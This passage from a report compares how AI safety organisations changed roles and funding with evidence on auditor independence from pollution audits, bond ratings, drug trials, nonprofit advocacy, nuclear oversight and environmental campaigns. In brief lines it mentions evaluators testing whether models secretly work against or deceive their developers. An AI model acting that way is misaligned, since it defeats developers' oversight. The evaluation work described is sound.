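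OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader partnership. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains its reasoning. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, the few organisations building it would probably have much more influence over the outcome than groups working only on its risks. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading candidates to build it. A close relationship with one of them could bring more safety research inside the lab, make such research more respectable elsewhere, and teach the funder how the field worked. Open Philanthropy said its case depended mainly on these benefits, not on what OpenAI would do with the money.

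Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties could have given Open Philanthropy unusually good information about OpenAI, but made it harder for outsiders to trust its judgement of the lab.

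Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if $30 million did not mean much to OpenAI, the lab must have given up the board seat for something else, the public support of a leading safety funder. On this view, Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI the benefit of its reputation as well as its money, and would find it harder to criticise the lab afterwards.

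Later critics asked whether the grant had sped up the development of dangerous AI. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have created its for-profit company sooner. Another participant replied that frontier research is unpredictable, so extra money pays for extra attempts, one of which might have produced the results that attracted Microsoft.

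Defenders of the grant also pointed out that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on its founders' $1 billion pledge. OpenAI's later figures weaken this defence, because they show that the grant equalled about 22% of the $137 million in cash that the nonprofit ever raised. OpenAI might still have found the money elsewhere, perhaps by asking its founders for more.

The benefits are even harder to measure. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made concrete differences to what OpenAI did. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that a director's influence is hard to establish. This account is not the concrete evidence Open Philanthropy had hoped to find, though it does not show that the board seat was useless.

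Many safety researchers made a similar choice by joining labs or founding them. In about 2022 Scott Alexander defended continued cooperation with the labs on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that cared about safety and could hand the lead to Facebook or China. Safety researchers also risked losing the labs' money, access to their models and the goodwill of other AI researchers.

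Alexander admitted that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. This seriously weakens the argument, which treats the race as a reason to support careful labs when the founding of such labs had helped cause it. The essay also predates ChatGPT, and MIRI's experience in 2023 suggests that the public was more receptive to open opposition than people in the field had assumed, though it does not show that opposition would have slowed AI.

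### The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety

The Future of Life Institute began as a grantmaker with friendly ties to people building AI. Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. But it was already campaigning too, and in the same month it published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

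In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The gift let the institute campaign without relying on labs or the field's usual funders. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a letter asking all labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a call to prohibit superintelligence.

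Buterin's gift therefore came before the letter, but GPT-4 probably determined the letter's timing. The weapons campaign shows that the institute was willing to oppose powerful bodies long before the gift. Its target changed in 2023, but it kept funding research, including fellowships for doctoral students, so it added a role without giving up the earlier one.

The Center for AI Safety went from agreeing with the labs to clashing with them in under a year. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In February 2024 the center's Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that most labs opposed.

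The center's view of the risk had not obviously changed. Its role changed because there was a chance to pass a law. The chief executives could sign a sentence about extinction without accepting any new duty, but the bill would have exposed their companies to audits and penalties. It revealed a disagreement about how to address the risk that the statement had been too general to expose.

The center kept some ties with labs, although most of them had opposed its bill. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's xAI on safety while the bill was going through the legislature, and Musk supported the bill. In 2025 the center and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions that labs went on to use to test their models.

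### Apollo Research: from nonprofit to company

Apollo Research began in May 2023 as a project under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handled its legal and financial affairs. Open Philanthropy was among its funders, according to a page by Luthien, another AI safety organisation that has decided to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo tested leading models under agreements with labs and was particularly interested in whether the models would secretly work against their developers.

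On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, which attracted more investors than it had room for. A separate product team would build tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with coding agents.

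The company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It also reserved two seats on its planned six-member board for directors independent of Apollo and its funders. These directors may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo took the first seat. One or two such directors can object but cannot outvote the rest of the board.

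Apollo Research had said since 2023 that it might one day change from a nonprofit to a company, so the idea predates its investors. By its account, customer demand came first and investors' money followed. Its main role as a company is still to complement labs, most recently with its team inside OpenAI. In September it argued that outside testing is meaningful only if evaluators have access equal to an employee's.

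Apollo's conflicts of interest have changed, however. It wants to sell monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include the labs it evaluates. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, a lab should not do other significant business with its embedded evaluators. If OpenAI became a major customer for Apollo's tools, Apollo would not meet this condition, even if its product team never spoke to its evaluators. There is no public evidence that OpenAI is such a customer.

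### What changed first

The five histories cover seven changes of role, because MIRI and OpenAI each changed twice. Several causes are uncertain, and the table gives the most likely order.

| Organisation and date | Before | After | What changed first | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, about 2003 | Trying to build superhuman AI | Supplementing labs with safety research | Belief about risk | Gradual end of the plan to build |
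| MIRI, 2020–2023 | Supplementing | Opposing labs and seeking a worldwide halt | Belief that its research would not succeed in time | ChatGPT, a new chief executive, then new donors |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Nonprofit alternative to corporate labs | Lab under a nonprofit's control | Belief about computing needs, or Musk's departure | Investors' money |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Lab with limits on investors' returns | Lab with ordinary shares, still under nonprofit control | Need for capital | Pressure from campaigners and attorneys general |
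| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Funding research and opposing autonomous weapons | Also opposing labs | Money | GPT-4 |
| Center for AI Safety, 2024 | Supplementing, with lab leaders' public support | Also opposing most labs | A chance to legislate | Labs' opposition to the bill |
| Apollo Research, 2026 | Complementing labs as a nonprofit | Complementing labs as a company | Customer demand | Investors' money |

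None of these changes of role began with a change in access to labs. This is less surprising given that Apollo is the only one of the five organisations whose work depends heavily on seeing a lab's unreleased models. Access would probably feature more in a history of METR.

Of the five organisations, three began opposing labs, one became a lab, and one turned a nonprofit service into a business. The two that became businesses wanted to grow beyond what donations would support, whereas the three campaigners could do much of their new work with public information and modest budgets. This pattern fits resource dependence theory, though the fit is apparent only in hindsight.

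MIRI and the Future of Life Institute fit poorly with Michels's expectation that established organisations soften. Both hardened their demands on labs when they already had money in reserve. But Max Weber, whose ideas Zald and Ash combined with Michels's, linked such softening to the replacement of a charismatic founder, and founders still have great influence at both organisations. Yudkowsky chairs MIRI's board, and the physicist Max Tegmark remains the public face of the Future of Life Institute.

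Five cases cannot show how common each path is, especially when all five are famous partly because they changed. They leave out groups that kept the same role for ten years and groups that failed, such as the Center for AI Policy, which started in 2023 to lobby Congress for strict rules and closed in 2025 after running out of money. The explanations for the changes also come largely from leaders, who have reasons to present a change as a considered response to events. A better study would start with every organisation in McAleese's tables, including those that have since closed, and record its role and main funders each year.

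### New organisations for new roles

Such a study would also need to track new organisations, because people in the field often found one to fill a role. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a lab that took safety more seriously. METR also split off from an existing group. When MIRI turned to campaigning, it left protests to other groups because it did not think it would be good at them.

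American law encourages this division of labour. A charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts may do only limited lobbying, so the Center for AI Safety lobbies through a separate Action Fund. MIRI is under the same restriction and cooperates with groups that are freer to lobby. Apollo's change also involved two legal entities, since the company bought assets from a nonprofit that still had money to spend on its original purpose.

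Existing organisations may also find it hard to change. MIRI lost researchers whose skills did not suit its new direction, and it had to find out whether its donors would support the change. A new group can choose staff and donors to suit its role. The field could therefore move towards opposition, or towards paid work for labs, while most existing organisations kept their existing roles.

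## Experiments and statistical studies: what payment and pressure do

Histories of single organisations can show what changed first, but money, leaders and public alarm often change at about the same time. Researchers in other fields have been better able to separate these causes. In India they randomised who chose and paid pollution auditors, and in the American bond market they compared a rating agency that changed its source of income with a rival that did not. Their results apply to AI only to the extent that AI evaluators resemble the auditors and rating agencies studied, and most AI evaluators need a lab's permission more than its money.

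### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to put a randomly chosen half of 473 factories under new rules for two years, while the others stayed under the old ones.

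The reform had four parts, and AI evaluation has rough equivalents for only some of them.

| Question | Reform in Gujarat | AI evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The lab, by agreement with the evaluator |
| Who pays? | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year | METR's donors for METR; Anthropic for Accenture |
| Who checks the auditor? | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning | Nobody, under the published terms of the main agreements |
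| Does accuracy affect pay? | Yes, in the second year: 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter | Not under the published terms |

Under the old rules, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants and found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The reform made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so an influx of more honest auditors can't explain the improvement. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

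The experiment's main weakness, which Duflo and colleagues acknowledge, is that it introduced all the new rules together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They argue that the rules depend on one another. Checks have less effect if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor more work, and assigning auditors at random helps less if the fee is too low to cover honest measurement. Under the old rules, the average factory paid about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking all the required samples.

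The old system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, but they still misreported. This suggests that Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund, which would rotate assessors and pay them centrally, would also need someone to check their work.

Accenture's paid work for Anthropic comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat before the reform, though a large consultancy has more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm does. Donors fund METR, so labs don't pay it a fee, but that is only part of what the reform changed. A lab still chooses whether to invite METR back, so METR could benefit from a reputation for being easy to work with.

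Two other differences limit the comparison. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that submitted no audit, whereas most labs face no such penalty for turning an evaluator away. Even so, roughly three in ten factories in the sample submitted no audit in a given year, some because they had shut or disputed that the rule covered them. A second team can also measure a factory's pollution. Such a team could rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, but it would find it much harder to check a judgement that the model is unlikely to deceive its developers.

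The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI labs. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the dirtiest ones had a reason to clean up once they expected accurate reports. Without a regulator that acts on bad results, more honest evaluation might not change how a lab behaves.

### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to study how the change affected ratings.

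One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year to an issuer in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the fees were probably higher or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

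This is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but it comes from one change at one agency half a century ago. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the benchmark, Moody's, already charged issuers, and S&P's earlier ratings might have been too harsh. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business when issuers can shop around, but denies that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings more accurate.

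One reason for doubt is that investors who already own a bond would also like it to have a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated companies on behalf of investors, and the client's position in the company biased the ratings. The bias was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and people in an experiment have no professional reputation to protect.

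This experiment is closer to METR's situation than S&P's switch is, because donors fund METR and at least one of them, Jaan Tallinn, has invested in Anthropic. The resemblance is still loose, because an investor who pays for a rating cares about that rating, whereas a donor may support an evaluator for years without any interest in a particular report. The finding about sophisticated investors suggests that evaluators could partly remedy bias by publishing enough evidence for informed outsiders to catch it. Ajeya Cotra has asked evaluators to do this, though partly for other reasons.

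Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single rating agency, where an internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. An AI evaluator could similarly separate the people who negotiate access with a lab from those who write the evaluation's conclusions. This would be difficult for METR and almost impossible for a group of five people.

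A shift as small as S&P's would be hard to notice in a report on AI risk. It would matter most near a threshold, such as the one for AI-driven research that METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed. An evaluator leaning slightly in the lab's favour could call the same evidence inconclusive.

### Company-funded drug studies

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship than either pollution or bonds. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

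Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results. The evidence was too limited to show whether sponsorship affected findings on harmful side effects.

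Sponsored studies scored at least as well as others on the usual checklist of methods, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that the usual checks could not explain the bias. The same caution applies to AI evaluators' checklists, including the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. A checklist can confirm that testers disclosed their methods and ties without showing whether they chose a question that suited the lab or summarised the answer too kindly.

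The review's weak point is that sponsors were not randomly assigned to studies. Companies may invest in the drugs most likely to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Newer data show a similar pattern, but the comparison is narrower. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined prominent trials with at least some company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of trials that also had other funders. Shared funding may have brought in people willing to publish disappointing results, or the other funders may have preferred riskier questions.

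The drug evidence applies best to labs' own safety reports, because a lab testing its own model resembles a drug company running its own trial. It applies less well to METR, which labs do not pay. But any evaluation is worth checking for a gap between its results and its conclusions. Readers of a heavily redacted report usually can't catch such a gap without help from a reviewer who can see the underlying evidence.

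### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

Many AI safety organisations advise on rules as well as testing models, and the best evidence on such advice comes from American regulation. Before a federal agency finalises a rule, it must generally publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Officials may give extra weight to a comment from a nonprofit because they assume the organisation has no commercial interest in the outcome.

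*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on government rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax filings of corporate foundations. The sample had 892 large companies that had commented at least once, and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented and received a grant from a corporate foundation. In the year after a gift, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor also commented on. The study compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years, so a lasting shared interest in, say, air pollution can't explain the increase.

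The comments were also more similar in content after a gift, and the researchers checked that the nonprofits were not using similar words to argue the opposite case. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were closer to a company's comment when one of its recent grantees had also commented.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them just when a relevant rule comes up. They cite a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay but began describing the evidence as "unclear" around the time of the gift. The statistics cannot show how many of the other cases were like this one, because companies did not choose their grantees at random.

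Even if companies pay only their allies to speak, officials who don't know about the gifts will overestimate how many independent groups hold the companies' view. Lawmakers could get a similarly skewed picture of opinion on AI if donors with Anthropic shares funded evaluators but not protest groups.

The study probably applies better to AI policy groups than to evaluators such as METR, whose reports deal more with particular models than with draft rules. Anthropic's gift to Public First is a clearer parallel, although that network spends its money on elections.

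A researcher could repeat the study for AI by comparing labs' responses to government consultations with those of groups their shareholders fund, but the money would be harder to trace. Bertrand and colleagues could follow only grants from corporate foundations, and had to leave out companies' direct gifts and large personal gifts by executives. Much of the Anthropic money that safety groups hope for would come from employees or from the company's own Public Benefit Fund, so tracking foundation grants would miss it.

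### Does government money silence nonprofits?

If corporate gifts bring nonprofits closer to their donors, government grants might make them quieter about government. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) tested this in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, using a national sample of 1,236 religious congregations surveyed in 1998 and a sample of nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul, which shrank from 229 organisations in 1980 to 156 by 1994.

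Congregations that received government money were more active than others in all eight kinds of political activity in the survey, after adjusting for size, religious tradition and community involvement. The difference was statistically significant for four of the eight. Of 12 estimates of how government money affected later lobbying in Minneapolis and St Paul, three were positive and nine showed no clear effect.

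Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that dependence can make an organisation cautious. They cite the relative passivity of some of Chicago's major Black churches during the civil rights movement, which another researcher traced to the mayor's patronage. But government money also gives an organisation a reason to lobby, if only to protect its own grant. An agency with few other suppliers will also find it harder to punish a critic.

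Later research mostly agrees. *Fear the Government?* (2016) combined 38 studies and found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy. Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, sorted 19 activities into types close to Young's three models. Nonprofits that got a larger share of their income from government did more of all three types, including pressuring it.

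There are exceptions. Independent Sector's *Unlocking the Impact of Funding on Nonprofit Advocacy*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that government funding was significantly linked to advocacy among human service nonprofits but not in other parts of the sector. In the European Union's lobbying register, groups that get a larger share of their budget from governments spend less on lobbying. Norwegian surveys from 1983 to 2013, analysed in *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026), suggest that the effect also depends on a country's institutions and on an organisation's existing access to policymakers.

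The largest gap in the American evidence is that it mostly counts activity without recording its content. A shelter that lobbies for a bigger grant and a shelter that attacks the governor's housing policy may score the same. Chaves and colleagues and Bertrand and colleagues can therefore both be right, because a nonprofit could speak up more often after receiving money and also agree with its funder more when it does.

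For AI safety organisations, these findings make it unlikely that a government contract alone would stop a group from taking part in politics. They are much weaker evidence of whether SaferAI, which reviewed the British institute's methods for a fee, would be willing to criticise the institute in public. SaferAI was the only bidder, which may give it some protection if an agency with few suppliers needs the ones it has. However, Chaves and colleagues left out organisations whose main purpose is advocacy. They guessed that government money would not quieten those either, but had no data.

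The results are harder to extend to labs. A nonprofit that wants more government money can bypass the officials who manage its grant and appeal to legislators and voters. An evaluator that wants more access to an unreleased model cannot appeal to anyone above the lab unless the law gives it a right of access. It can campaign for such a law, but this may take years, and the lab can reduce its access in the meantime. A useful study would therefore compare what an evaluator publishes about labs that give it access with what it publishes about labs that do not, using tests of similar difficulty. METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen could provide part of the comparison, though METR has seen much less of those companies' private information.

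### Radical protesters and moderate groups

Research on outside pressure has focused on the radical flank effect, in which a radical group changes support for moderate ones. The radicals may increase that support by making moderates look more reasonable, or reduce it by making the public dislike the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Some participants read about a movement that included a radical group, and others read about one that did not. The radical group increased support for the movement's moderate group, apparently because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not.

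People may react differently to a protest that makes them late for work than to a short description of one in a survey. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues therefore surveyed 1,415 people before and after a real disruptive campaign by Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This study is more realistic than an experiment, but it is harder to tell what caused the change, because people who started following climate news for some other reason might have noticed both groups.

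Other experiments have been less encouraging for radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, found no benefit to a moderate group. Reading about extreme protests reduced support for the protesters, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests had larger effects. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of those who held a peaceful rally, but Nylund found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

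In these studies, people who use extreme tactics fairly consistently lose some public support. The results differ on whether the tactics help moderates and whether they harm the cause. This may be partly because the studies covered different protests and moderate groups and measured support differently, so averaging the results into a single rule would be a mistake.

MIRI and PauseAI have radical agendas but use lawful tactics, so Simpson's results suggest that their demands alone should not make milder groups more popular. Stop AI, which uses blockades, is more likely to have that effect. It could make a group such as Encode look moderate, while becoming less popular itself. However, far fewer people know of Stop AI than of Just Stop Oil, and it can't change how people see other groups if they have never heard of it.

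AI campaigners also often need to persuade people other than the public, such as a governor, a committee chair or a lab's executives, who know the organisations personally and may hold grudges. Anton Leicht complained that politicians dealing with SB 1047 treated the safety movement as a single bloc, which would be a negative flank effect among politicians even if the effect on voters were positive. An experiment could show participants an account of a Stop AI blockade, a PauseAI march or no protest, and then ask for their views on a moderate group and its bill. Including legislative staff as well as the public would test Leicht's claim more directly.

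Radicals might help evaluators, though none of these studies measured this effect. A lab facing protesters who want it shut down may be more welcoming to METR and offer it better terms in order to look responsible. But the lab could also become more secretive, especially if it feared that protesters would publicise anything it showed an evaluator.

### Larger governments and larger nonprofit sectors

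Weisbrod expected nonprofits to fill gaps that government leaves, whereas Salamon expected governments and nonprofits to grow together. *Complementary or Supplementary?* (Lu and Xu, 2018) combined 30 studies of whether places with larger governments have larger or smaller nonprofit sectors. The overall relationship was somewhere between zero and slightly positive.

This counts against a simple version of Weisbrod's theory, but it only weakly supports Salamon, who would have expected a clearly positive relationship. Rich places may have larger governments and more charities simply because they can afford both.

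The size of the whole nonprofit sector is too broad a measure to show what would happen to AI testing. Hospitals and care homes account for much of the money nonprofits handle, and governments have paid for such services for decades. AI evaluation, by contrast, has a handful of organisations, a few donors who could double a group's income with one donation, and government institutes that are only about three years old.

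A result near zero in a study of total income could also hide a fall in donations that government contracts made up for. That change of funder would matter a great deal for an evaluator that might have to criticise the government's own testing.

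## Earlier fields compared: nuclear safety, the environment, hospitals and product testing

Experiments can isolate the effect of a fee or a gift, but they seldom follow an organisation for more than a few years, whereas histories of older safety fields cover decades. In nuclear safety, environmental protection, hospital inspection and product testing, small groups took on work that larger institutions neglected, or tried to change what those institutions did. Some won legal powers, some became businesses, and some are still protesting. Most of the cases are American.

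### Nuclear technology

The first people to campaign over nuclear technology had helped to build it. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms on scientists for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed what is now the Federation of American Scientists in Washington and lobbied for civilian control with money from members and sympathisers. Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill, which President Truman signed in August 1946. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

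The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The act kept strict secrecy, gave the armed forces a formal channel to the commission, and gave the federation no legal role. Some scientists became official advisers, which put them at risk when they disagreed with policy. Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the commission's main advisory committee, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and lost his security clearance in 1954. That year the commission also became responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974, when it gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

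In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group best known for suing polluters and federal agencies, did some nuclear monitoring that the US and Soviet governments had failed to agree on. On 28 May it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. American officials had argued that a test ban would be hard to verify, and NRDC wanted to prove them wrong. Within seven weeks its scientists had installed the first instruments in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

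NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million and called the project NRDC's largest to date. NRDC said it would be interested in handing the stations over to the US government. Some officials quietly helped, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they agreed to watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a measuring device the White House favoured. NRDC was supplementing its own government's work, opposing its policy, and relying on the Soviet government for access.

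Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, credit the project with helping to restart stalled negotiations. In September 1990 the Senate approved two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. NRDC had wanted a full ban, which the United States has still not ratified. Successive administrations wanted to keep testing new warhead designs, so verification had probably never been the main obstacle to a full ban. AI evaluators could likewise show that a safety rule is workable, only for a lab or ministry to find another reason to reject it.

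After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened that December. INPO is funded by the companies it inspects. It reviews and rates each plant and keeps the report confidential. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) explains that INPO gets results because it briefs chief executives in person, can take a problem to a company's board, and issues ratings that affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members resisted during the first five years, after which the industry gave INPO more authority.

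Companies accepted such intrusive reviews partly because they would share the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner has to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

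According to figures from Wallace, a former nuclear executive, a typical plant ran at 63% of capacity in the 1980s and 91% three decades later, while automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. Not all of this improvement can be credited to INPO, since the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. But the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

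Newer companies are less keen to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, questioned how well INPO's model would fit smaller reactors, while another company, Oklo, hoped to join. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. The government could therefore rely more on private oversight while newer companies remain outside it.

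The NRC also stations its own inspectors at the plants. It authorised the scheme in 1977 and expanded it after Three Mile Island until every plant had at least two. Federal regulations require the owner to give these inspectors a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's. The regulations also forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Bak-Coleman points out that embedded AI evaluation borrows from this model. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have similar desks and access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

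Inspectors can miss a problem even when they have a legal right to be on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The plant had resident inspectors and was a member of INPO.

### The environment

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) grew out of a lawsuit against the spraying of DDT, an insecticide, on Long Island. Scientists and a lawyer founded it in 1967, and "sue the bastards" became its unofficial motto. The federal government banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

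By the late 1980s EDF was also willing to negotiate. Campaigners had begun attacking McDonald's over its polystyrene burger boxes, and its general counsel, Shelby Yastrow, came to believe the company would have to give way. EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins* recounts how Yastrow used a planned television appearance with Fred Krupp, EDF's director, to start talking to him. They reached a tentative agreement in August 1990. Three months later, McDonald's said it would phase out the boxes.

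Kellogg's report on a lecture by two members of the joint task force describes its rules. EDF took no money, McDonald's did not have to follow its advice, and either side could disagree with the other. EDF's staff spent a month working in the restaurants to learn how they operated. The task force proposed 42 measures, and McDonald's cut its waste and saved about $1 million. EDF had worried that other environmental groups would accuse it of "sleeping with the enemy". It had no legal power over McDonald's and owed much of its bargaining power to protesters it did not control.

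Greenpeace stayed confrontational. It led a campaign against McDonald's over beef in 1989, according to UC San Diego (2008), and it refuses money from companies and governments. But it would negotiate once a campaign had worked. In 2006 it accused McDonald's of selling chicken raised on soya from cleared Amazon rainforest. McDonald's joined Greenpeace in pressing its suppliers, and within months the main traders had agreed to stop buying soya from newly cleared land in the region.

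In forestry, foundations funded a new kind of partnership. Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit, and the following year environmental groups and businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to certify well-managed forests. The MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* lists a $100,000 grant in 1992 to establish the FSC. In 2001 the Ford Foundation gave the FSC $5 million, according to GreenBiz's *Forest Stewards in the Green* (2001).

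The Rockefeller Brothers Fund openly says that it paid for standards, helped set up a group of corporate buyers to create demand for certified wood, and funded environmental groups' outreach to grassroots campaigners who "might otherwise have been hostile". Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) argues that foundations' coordinated grants not only moderated existing groups but also built a field around certification and drew environmental groups into it.

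Protest still mattered, since most shops had little reason to demand certified wood. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against the retailer Home Depot for two years before the company promised in 1999 to favour certified wood. However, *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (2017) found that foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 favoured older groups and those that avoided protest. This is a longer record of the pattern that critics suspect in AI safety funding, though it does not prove that donors wanted to silence protesters.

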